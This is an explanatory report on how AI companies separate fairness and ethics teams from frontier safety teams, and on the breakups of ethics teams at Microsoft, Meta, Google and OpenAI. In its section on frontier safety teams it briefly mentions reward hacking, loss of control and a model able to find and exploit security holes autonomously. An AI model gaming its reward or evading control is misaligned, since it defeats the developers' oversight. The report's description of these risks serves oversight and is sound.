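# How AI Developers Divide Responsible-AI Work from Frontier Safety Work

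## What the two kinds of team do and why they are separate

Most large AI developers divide the work of finding and reducing harm from their models between two sets of teams. One deals with bias, privacy and other harms of products that people already use. The other deals with severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with building a weapon, or behavior that the developers cannot control. Company documents still often cover both kinds of harm together. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at Nvidia, a chipmaker that also builds AI models, would assess an advanced model. It names four hazards: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale.

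A company's *risk list* is the set of harms it identifies in a policy, framework or model report as ones it manages. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5, for example, covers both bias and hacking skill. Each harm on the list should have a *risk owner*, the person or team responsible for measuring and reducing it. Someone who can test whether a model rejects too many women's job applications rarely knows how to test whether it could guide a chemist through making a nerve agent. At most large developers, different teams do these two kinds of testing.

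### A fairness audit

A *responsible-AI team* works mainly on bias, fairness, privacy, transparency and other harms of AI products already in use. Some companies call it an ethics team or a responsible innovation team. It spends much of its time reviewing what other people want to launch. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team, for example, advises on any system whose foreseeable use or misuse could change someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), that team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019. Reviewers across the company also handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same twelve months.

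A good review usually relies on a measurement, and the classic one is a fairness audit. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. The team runs the software on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all of whom experienced recruiters have judged to be qualified. It wrongly rejects 80 of the men (8%) and 200 of the women (20%). With samples this large, the gap of 12 percentage points is about eight times the standard error, so chance does not explain it.

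The engineers then look for a cause. Suppose they find that the software marks applicants down for breaks in employment, which more of the women have. They remove that feature, retrain the model and test it on 2,000 new applications. It now wrongly rejects 90 men (9%) and 110 women (11%). The remaining gap of two percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be noise. The team writes up both rounds of testing in a model card, a short document on what a model is for and where it fails, and notes which groups it had too little data to compare.

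Comparing wrongful rejections was a judgment by the team. It could instead have compared how many unqualified applicants the software let through, or what share of each sex it passed. When the share of applicants who are qualified differs between the groups, a useful screening tool generally cannot equalize all three measures. Someone has to decide which measure matters most, and that decision depends on law and values as much as on statistics.

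### A dangerous-capability evaluation

A *frontier safety team* works on severe risks from the most capable models by testing for dangerous capabilities, researching alignment, or both. A *dangerous capability* is a model ability that could enable mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. *Alignment* means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. An alignment researcher might check whether a model has learned to collect its training reward without doing the task, or trace which parts of the network produce a given behavior.

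Capability testing is the more formal half of the work. It follows a *frontier safety framework*, a company's published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for responding when a model crosses a threshold. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a fairly typical example. It covers five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft has described low, medium, high and critical risk for the first three, but not yet for loss of control and manipulation, which it is still researching how to test.

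Microsoft staff first screen a model by running benchmarks of general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, during training and again before release. A model that does well enough goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to get the most out of it by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, connecting it to tools, and improving the prompts. They then rate it on each capability. If a rating is high or critical, engineers must add safeguards and test again until it falls to medium or low. If they cannot lower it that far, Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment.

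Microsoft defines its risk thresholds in words, so testers have to turn them into something they can measure. A model poses a high weapons risk if, among other things, it gives "meaningful uplift" to a person with a general scientific education who is trying to make a known weapon. Suppose testers decide beforehand that an uplift of 10 percentage points is meaningful. They recruit 80 science graduates and give them a harmless laboratory-planning task that requires the same skills. Half may use only the internet, and 8 of those 40 succeed (20%). The other half may also use the model, with its safeguards off, and 22 of 40 succeed (55%). The uplift is 35 points, well above the threshold even allowing for the small groups, so the testers rate the model high-risk.

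The engineers train the model to refuse such requests and add a filter that blocks suspicious exchanges. A new group of 40 graduates attempts the task with the protected model, and 10 succeed (25%). The uplift over the internet-only group has fallen to 5 points, but with groups of this size the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the true figure could still be above the 10-point limit. A careful team would explain this uncertainty to whoever decides on the release, and ask for a bigger trial or a restricted release.

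Models do cross these lines. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. Given suitable tools and access, the model can discover security holes that nobody knew about and work out how to attack a wide range of hardened systems through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model, so a top rating does not by itself prevent release. A team can run every test described here without having any *stop authority*, the recognized power to delay or block a model's training or release. At Microsoft, the testers' results go to executive officers with a recommendation, and the officers or their delegates decide.

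The two jobs differ most in the evidence available. The auditor has thousands of real applications, each with a known right answer. The capability tester is trying to forecast an event that everyone hopes will never happen, using the results of a few dozen volunteers on a substitute task.

A third function, *trust and safety*, writes and enforces the rules against misuse of a product. It overlaps with responsible AI on abusive content and with frontier safety on hacking and weapons. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that one of the company's groups, the Content Adversarial Red Team, ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which specialists attacked Google's own systems. Such specialists cover areas including child safety and harmful content. Much of what outsiders loosely call "AI safety" at a consumer company is trust and safety work, so a team with "safety" in its name is best classified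 by what it tests.

### Two starting points

Responsible-AI teams grew out of corporate promises. Google (2025) says it adopted its AI Principles in 2018 and was among the first in the industry to adopt such principles. Microsoft commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI the same year and produced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its product groups, in 2019. Companies needed people to interpret their principles and review products against them, and looked for them in social science, law and the young field of fairness research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces that field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Researchers in the field tend to attribute a system's harms to inequality in the society that supplied its data and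 purposes, and to ask whose interests the system serves.

Frontier safety teams began at DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic, laboratories whose founders set out to build general AI. Roytburg and Miller trace the teams' ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end in catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned that worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking (a system scores well by a route nobody intended) and scalable oversight (people must supervise work that they cannot check in full). Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, also shaped the field by treating the prevention of human extinction as a moral priority. The teams recruited mostly machine-learning researchers,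 and security specialists joined them as models became useful to hackers.

The formal frameworks are newer still. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Microsoft bases its own framework on them. METR lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Nvidia.

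At the older companies, part of the separation comes from the order in which the work began. Microsoft had been running a responsible-AI program for about six years when it published its first frontier framework in February 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as a complement to the company's existing responsibility practices. Neither company needed to decide to separate work on bias from work on bioweapons, because the newer work came with its own specialists and the older work already had its own program. At a laboratory founded to build general AI, frontier safety work could come first.

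Developers have dissolved teams of both kinds. Microsoft, Meta and Google have broken up ethics teams, and OpenAI has created and dissolved several frontier safety units. A report that a team was "disbanded" may describe a *transfer*, in which the team ends but its staff and duties continue under other managers. Sometimes the staff become an *embedded team*, which works inside a product or research group and reports to its head. The team's *reporting line*, the chain of managers from the team up to the chief executive or the board, then runs through the head of the group whose work the team judges.

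### Reasons for keeping them apart

There is also a practical case for the division, which Microsoft makes in its framework. The framework treats bias and discrimination as residual risks that depend on how and where someone uses a model, under laws and norms that vary by country, and it leaves much of their evaluation to whoever builds the model into a product. A model's ability to design pathogens, by contrast, stays with it wherever it is used. Google draws a similar line between model and application. It says new models go before a launch review forum at Google DeepMind, while applications go through central risk reviews and their own forums.

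This distinction is sensible, but it is a matter of degree. Bias in a base model carries over to every product built on it, so some bias is a property of the model too. The danger of a model that could help someone build weapons depends partly on filters and access rules added later, which is why Microsoft's risk assessment takes them into account.

Putting both sorts of harm on one scale is harder than it sounds, and Nvidia's attempt is instructive. Simkin and colleagues score every hazard from 1 to 64 with a single formula:

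Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Two hazards from Simkin and colleagues' list illustrate the formula, using inputs that seem reasonable. Bias in a hiring model is frequent (4), lasting but gradual (2 + 0.5), and hard to detect and evenly spread (1 + 1), which gives 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20. Help with a biological weapon is very improbable (1), permanent and rapid (2 + 1), and hidden and random (2 + 2), which gives 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. Hiring bias scores well above a possible epidemic because the formula has no term for how many people are hurt. The inputs are debatable, and Simkin and colleagues concede that making such different risks directly comparable is the difficult part. Adding a term for the number of victims would fix this example, but people would then disagree over how to weigh a harm that is happening against a far larger one that may never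 happen.

That argument is the main dispute between the two research communities. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" from the ethics side, which holds that attention to improbable catastrophes draws money, talent and public concern away from harm that AI is already doing, which falls disproportionately on marginalized communities. The engineering side replies with a "scoping argument", which holds that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. Neither seems to me decisive as an argument about company structure, but each includes a claim that can be tested.

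The distraction argument holds inside a company only if the two kinds of team share a budget, so that adding a post to one means one fewer for the other. The scoping argument is a reasonable objection to broad social critique but a very weak one to the hiring audit above, which is as exact as anything on the capability side.

### How far apart the research communities are

Two studies have measured how separate the fields these teams recruit from are. Both count publications, not company staff, so they describe the hiring pool but cannot show who works with whom inside Google or OpenAI.

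Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to remove false matches and kept 6,442 papers, of which only 9.5% matched keywords from both lists. They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

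Their best-known figure deserves more caution. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the network as a whole, where a few prolific authors connect everybody, and it is weak evidence that a handful of people hold safety and ethics together. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists. The keyword test is crude, but it suggests that many individuals have touched on both subjects, even if they seldom bring the two camps together.

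Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both. On those scores, 95.4% of papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 covered both agendas without joining them, 59 were attempts to bridge them, and 32 were attacks on the other field.

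"Disengaged" suggests more hostility than the scores can show, since a paper on fair lending falls into that category if it keeps to its subject and never mentions runaway AI. The scoring also required judgment. The human and machine scores agreed only moderately until Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. Still, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did not refer to the other field at all, which is simpler to count.

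The same study found a good deal of common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they dealt with, and identified seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The fields approach these risks differently. With opaque models, for example, an ethics researcher wants an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to see inside the network to monitor and control it. The fields overlap most directly in their work on teaching models human values. About 31% of the bridging papers took up moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. The two fields overlap little on technical robustness. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with resistance to attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

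Some problems involve both fields because a remedy from one causes harm that the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models against marginalized groups. A filter that one team installs to block abuse can therefore raise an error rate that another team has already measured, and neither team will know unless someone repeats the fairness audit.

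## Judging what was lost when Microsoft, Meta and Google broke up ethics teams

Nobody repeats a fairness audit unless it is part of someone's job. When a company breaks up an ethics team, an outsider needs to know whether jobs like that survived, and headlines are a poor guide. "Company lays off ethics team" can describe seven lost jobs, and "company reorganizes ethics team" can describe the end of work that nobody else picked up. Five questions help to tell such cases apart:

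1. How many of the team's staff left the company?
2. Where did the rest go?
3. Which of the team's duties have a new owner?
4. Which reviews stopped?
5. Who does the new manager answer to?

A company can answer the first two questions with a headcount. The questions about duties and reviews are harder, because a manager can accept a duty when the change is announced and let it lapse a year later. The best check is to compare the number of reviews before and after the change, along with the number of launches. If reviews double while launches quadruple, the share of launches reviewed has halved. The last question matters because a manager whose success depends on shipping a product has a reason to hurry its reviewers.

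Several of the teams had nearly identical names, so it helps to set them out by date.

| When | Company and team | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Parted with both leaders and put the team under a new executive |
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | Closed the team |
| October 2022 and March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Moved most of the staff elsewhere, then laid off the rest |
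| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Split the team between other groups |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Moved most of the staff to trust and safety |

Only Microsoft's final layoffs and the split of Meta's Responsible AI team happened in 2023, though people often call all of these breakups the ethics cuts of 2023.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Ethics and Society was part of Microsoft's AI organization and reported up through John Montgomery, a corporate vice president there. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* first reported the team's elimination, drawing on interviews with staff and a recording of an internal meeting. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere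 in Microsoft. On March 6, 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people, the remaining staff learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

About seven people therefore lost their jobs in the layoffs. Citing the 2020 figure alongside the 2023 layoffs without mentioning the transfers makes the layoffs look four times as large.

The team's work is better documented than where its people went. The Office of Responsible AI, which survived, writes the company's rules and principles, and Ethics and Society helped product designers apply them. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the Office's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job was to show them and to write rules where none existed. For the hiring software in the earlier example, the Office would supply the requirement to test for bias, but someone would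 still have to work with the engineers to decide which errors to compare and how to treat gaps in applicants' work histories.

One of the team's tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined and discussed the harm a planned product could do during development, when the product was still easy to change. The team published a set of such tools for other companies to use.

The Microsoft team's last big assignment was to find the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft products. In 2022 its staff examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from text. A prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. In a memo, the team warned that this could harm artists and Microsoft's brand. They proposed blocking the names of living artists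 and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea and launched the tool in its test countries anyway. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. A dated list of the memo's recommendations, with the decision on each, would settle the matter, and an auditor is entitled to ask for one. The team still existed when the tool launched in October 2022, so having an ethics team did not guarantee that the company would take its advice.

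In the recording, Montgomery explained the October transfers to the team. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. The pressure was "very very high", he said, and much of the team would move to other parts of the organization because of it. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. A lot of money was at stake, since Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

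This is unusually good evidence of motive because it comes from the manager in charge, speaking privately. It explains the transfers better than it explains the layoffs, which came five months later amid company-wide cuts.

Montgomery also assured staff that the team was "evolving", with more of the work moving to individual product teams and the central hub handing over some of its abilities and responsibilities. Staff who stayed in the hub said it was then too small to carry out its plans, and it no longer existed after March. Microsoft responded publicly to the layoffs by saying that its overall investment in responsible AI was still rising. It said it had added people in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI over the previous six years, which does not rule out a fall in the latest year.

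Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave better figures two months later, in May 2023. He wrote that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Seven more jobs would have added about 5% to the full-time group. These figures support Microsoft's claim that most of its responsible-AI work survived, but they don't show whether anyone took over the design help, which the Office did not provide. Anyone who gives that help inside a product team now answers to the head of the product. The old reporting line was hardly independent either, because it ran through an executive under orders to move quickly.

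### Meta's two teams

Meta ended two ethics teams fourteen months apart. The Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff, who worked with product teams and outside specialists to spot possible harms in new products and in changes to Facebook and Instagram. Its work extended beyond AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded it. A spokesperson said Meta remained committed to the team's goals and that most of its members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though Meta did not guarantee them new jobs.

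Almost none of the five questions can be answered for this team from public information. Meta did not say how many people eventually left, and it named no new owner for the team's work. "Similar work elsewhere" may be accurate, but two dozen people spread across a company of Meta's size can no longer review a product together, and a product manager who wants advice no longer knows whom to ask.

Meta's Responsible AI team, created in 2019, looked for problems in how the company trained its models, including whether the training data was diverse enough. In June 2022 Meta moved it into the Social Impact team. Business Insider reported that layoffs in 2023 had left little of the team, and that it had never had much autonomy because its proposals had to go through long negotiations with other groups. That November The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta was splitting up what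 remained. Most members went to the generative AI product group and others to the group that builds AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the team's members would continue to support that work across the company.

The November change was a transfer by the definition used here. The loss of staff came in the earlier layoffs, which got far less attention. The generative AI group built Meta's Llama models, and its head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. A specialist who joined the group could test a model for bias much earlier than before, but worked for the person responsible for shipping that model.

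The move also favored generative AI over Meta's older systems. Meta used machine learning to rank posts, moderate content and deliver ads long before it had a chatbot, and a specialist in the generative AI group had no obvious reason to keep auditing those systems. Fairness work on them was the duty most likely to be left with no one responsible for it.

A legal settlement required Meta to keep performing one such duty, whichever team did it. Under the June 2022 agreement with the US Justice Department, Meta had to reduce differences by sex and estimated race in who saw its housing ads. An independent reviewer checked the results, and a court was to oversee the agreement until June 2026.

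### Google's researchers

Google had one ethics team that published research and another that reviewed products, and it broke them up in different ways.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper critical of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, to try to stabilize them (Grant and Bass, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, 2021). It dismissed Mitchell the next day, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. Croak, a vice president of engineering, reported to Jeff Dean, the head of AI research. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes her new group as a center of expertise in responsible AI.

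Two leaders left, and several senior colleagues followed them. The others stayed in the research division. Launch reviews continued because another team ran them.

Croak's center went on to do useful work on fairness. In 2022 it helped Google adopt a ten-tone skin scale, developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, to check whether image software worked equally well for everyone. The usual scale had six tones, too few of them dark, because a dermatologist had designed it to predict sensitivity to ultraviolet light. By the end of the year Google was using Monk's scale in its phones, photo app and image search.

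That is good evidence that fairness research continued under Croak. It is much weaker evidence that staff were free to publish criticism of a technology the company was counting on, which was the issue in Gebru's case. None of the five questions measures the loss of that freedom very well, because papers that staff are afraid to write don't appear in a headcount or a list of reviews.

### Google's reviewers

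Google's product review team was called Responsible Innovation, like Meta's. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes the team's methods. Reviewers estimated how severe, likely and frequent a possible harm would be. They also considered the harm of not launching, for example when a medical tool might help patients who had no alternative. They could then approve the project, approve it with recommendations or send it back for rework. A group within the team, ProFair, tested products for bias.

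Google's review of its text-to-image models, Parti and Imagen, shows how the process could work. Reviewers saw that letting the models generate people freely would allow deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked images of people even in internal testing. Employees who tried the models complained, because rival products had no such ban. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing classifier could reliably pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the ban to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. That addressed much of the deepfake risk, but Imagen still tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release it for the time being.

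In that case the review shaped the product and helped hold it back. That depended on the engineers asking for a review, and accounts differ on whether they had to. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says a team "can request" a review before launch. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that most teams did not have to consult the reviewers. But Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* says the company reviewed all its generative AI projects. Most likely, review became standard for generative AI and remained optional for much else.

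Google announced about 12,000 layoffs in January 2023 and did not say how many were ethics staff, though some may well have been. Neither Google's own reports nor the press accounts of Responsible Innovation describe the breakup of an ethics team that year. In April, Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind. Responsible-AI research stayed in Google Research, where the team got a new boss, senior vice president James Manyika, but was not broken up.

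Meanwhile, the number of reviews more than doubled, from 2022 to over 500 in 2023 by Google's count, and most were of plans to put generative models into products. Wired later put the team at about 30 people, which works out to about 17 reviews each. That is a heavy load if every review is as involved as Imagen's. LaMDA, the language model behind Google's early chatbot experiments, had needed eleven reviews by the end of 2022. The team did have help from 423 employees in 98 offices who spent part of their time that year as advisers on the AI Principles, and some divisions, such as Google Cloud, ran their own reviews.

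Google had also begun to move responsible-AI work into its general risk management. In 2022 it put the Responsible Innovation team into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. In 2023 it was merging AI reviews into the process it used for all other company risks, which would make the first check on a product routine.

Google broke up the team in January 2024, as Wired first reported. According to Digital Watch's summary, Gennai was suddenly no longer its leader, and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, within the global affairs division. That is about 27 of the team's 30 people. Employees doubted that Google could keep its promise of responsible development. Google replied that the change put responsible AI at the center of its trust and safety work and that the reviews would continue, but it gave few details of how.

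On the first two questions, Google comes out better than Microsoft, since nearly everyone kept a job and stayed together. It is less clear whether they kept the same duties. Trust and safety staff usually check products against a written policy, while a Responsible Innovation reviewer could ask whether Google should build the product at all, and on what terms. Reviewers who move to a new department can keep asking those questions only if their new managers want them to.

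In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained the changes more fully in *Building for our AI future*. He told employees that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai said the changes would make responsibility clearer at every level. The memo also presented the company's reorganization as a way to work faster. That is not necessarily a bad sign, because a reviewer who sits near the developers can catch a problem before it becomes hard to fix.

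### The same duties from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft has published the most numbers. Its review totals for the year to June 2026, given earlier, show that central review is still active. They are less informative about the work Ethics and Society did, because a review usually judges a design that already exists, whereas the team worked with designers while they were still choosing one. Microsoft does not publish the number of products that got such help before their design was settled, which would be a useful figure.

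Tracing the Responsible AI team's former duties at Meta is hard because it means following them through at least two reorganizations. Most of the team had moved into the generative AI group, which Meta split up in 2025. The company then gathered its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks in its products. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. Judging by the documents, it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta laid off staff in its risk organization, citing its progress with automation.

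These reviews were broader than any that either ethics team had carried out, and they were the obvious place for the teams' duties to go. But a count of reviews can mislead, because an automated system can process every launch and still miss a harm that nobody thought to put in the questionnaire. Meta's total number of reviews could also rise while people examine fewer launches.

Google kept publishing annual reports but changed what it counted. In its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), Google said its Content Adversarial Red Team had carried out more than 150 exercises, and the 2026 edition gives the higher count mentioned earlier. Neither edition gives a total for AI Principles reviews, so that published count ends at the 500 reached in 2023. The two measures are not interchangeable. A red-team exercise is a good way to find out whether someone can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous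 advice, but it will not normally show that the chatbot gives worse career advice to women or that a product is a bad idea.

Google's published evidence on bias has also shrunk. The 2025 report includes two standard bias tests, WinoBias and BBQ, among the checks on Google's open Gemma models. WinoBias tests whether a model assumes that a pronoun refers to the person whose job fits a gender stereotype. The 2026 report does not mention bias or fairness testing. A short corporate report can leave out ongoing work, so it makes sense to check the model card for each release next.

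One duty did disappear in February 2025, when Google rewrote its original AI Principles and dropped a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In 2022 Responsible Innovation was piloting a way to apply the surveillance ban. Reviewers would look first at how a customer meant to use a system, then at who the customer was, and finally at safeguards such as compulsory blurring of faces. Reviewers can still object to a surveillance product, but they can no longer cite a published promise that Google will not build it.

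In early 2026 two people in different parts of Google still led its responsibility work. Richardson signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) as vice president for trust and safety, and King signed it as vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind. That summer Google announced another move, in which an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for the global affairs division in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

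The most detailed account is *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, in which the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users, so it did both responsible-AI and frontier safety work. It was moving from DeepMind to global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Some members feared that they would lose independence. They also feared that they would know less about the work of the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and so might not know which questions to ask. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

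Google answered that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. In 2024 Pichai had said that responsible-AI teams were moving into DeepMind because they needed to be close to the models. The team was now moving out of DeepMind, and Google has not said how many of the 90 had made the earlier move.

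Nobody reported layoffs, and the team appears to have kept its duties, so formally this was a transfer. To test the staff's worry about access, Google could compare the periods before and after September 2026 on how many weeks ahead of release the team received each new Gemini model and how often developers changed a model because of the team's findings.

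## Following frontier safety work through OpenAI's reorganizations

The Google team that moved in 2026 did both responsible-AI and frontier safety work. OpenAI, by contrast, set up separate units for frontier safety from 2023 on, and since 2024 it has closed or reorganized at least one of them every year. These units did quite different jobs, and losing one could matter much more than losing another, but press accounts often list them together as safety teams that OpenAI shut down.

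| Unit | Period | Task | Leaders | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Remaining staff joined other research groups |
| Safety Systems | From 2023 | Reduce harm from models in use | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain | Still operating in August 2026 |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; end disputed | Test new models for catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Separate leads for each kind of risk |
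| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on readiness for more capable AI | Miles Brundage | Economists went to the chief economist, others to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Disputed | Joshua Achiam | Seven staff moved to other teams |

### Three teams for three generations of model

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work by how advanced the models were. Safety Systems dealt with the models already in ChatGPT, Preparedness with the most capable new ones, and Superalignment with future systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI announced Superalignment and Preparedness as new teams with new work, so some accounts are only partly right when they describe one trust and safety team splitting into three. Safety Systems came closest to trust and safety in the usual sense.

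Dividing the work this way depends on good handovers between teams, since new models soon go into use. Suppose Preparedness finds that a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen. Safety Systems then has to build a filter, and someone has to repeat the original test to see whether the filter works. If the two teams have separate managers and a launch date is close, that second test can easily be missed.

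The boundaries between the teams did not last. Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over Safety Systems from Weng in 2024. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), Heidecke's work covered both model alignment and the preparedness evaluations, which had belonged to the other two teams in 2023.

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

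Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led Superalignment with Leike, an alignment researcher. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over those four years. A team like this needs a lot of compute because testing a way to control large models means training and running them, and chips used for that can't be used for the next product.

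The promise could be read in two ways. Under the more generous reading, the team could use a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips at any time for four years. Under the other, it had a total budget equal to a fifth of one year's output from those chips, or an average of 5% of their output each year. Both readings were based on a 2023 total, so the team's share of OpenAI's computing power would shrink as the company bought more chips. If capacity quadrupled, the team would get 5% of the new total under the generous reading and just over 1% under the other.

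The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team the same month. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune later reported that the team never got the 20%, and The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI, repeated this in its account of the year's departures.

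Leike's complaint, which Fortune's reporting supports, is good evidence that OpenAI did not keep its compute promise to this team. Leike was in a position to know, and he made the complaint under his own name. The size of the shortfall is much less certain because only OpenAI has the usage logs. It is also unclear whether the alignment researchers who stayed had any claim to the unused compute. A board that approves a promise like this should write down what total the percentage refers to and who gets the allocation if the team closes, then check every quarter how much compute the team has received.

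Alignment research continued under John Schulman, another cofounder, until he left for Anthropic that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that by then only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He described people "individually giving up", not a coordinated walkout. The Obsolete Newsletter reports a loss of more than half, but Kokotajlo's numbers imply 14 out of 30, or 47%. His figure is one former employee's estimate and covers more than Superalignment, but it is useful because it counts the people doing safety work regardless of team.

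### AGI Readiness

OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. This made it closer to a policy group than to a frontier safety team, so closing it did not remove a set of model tests.

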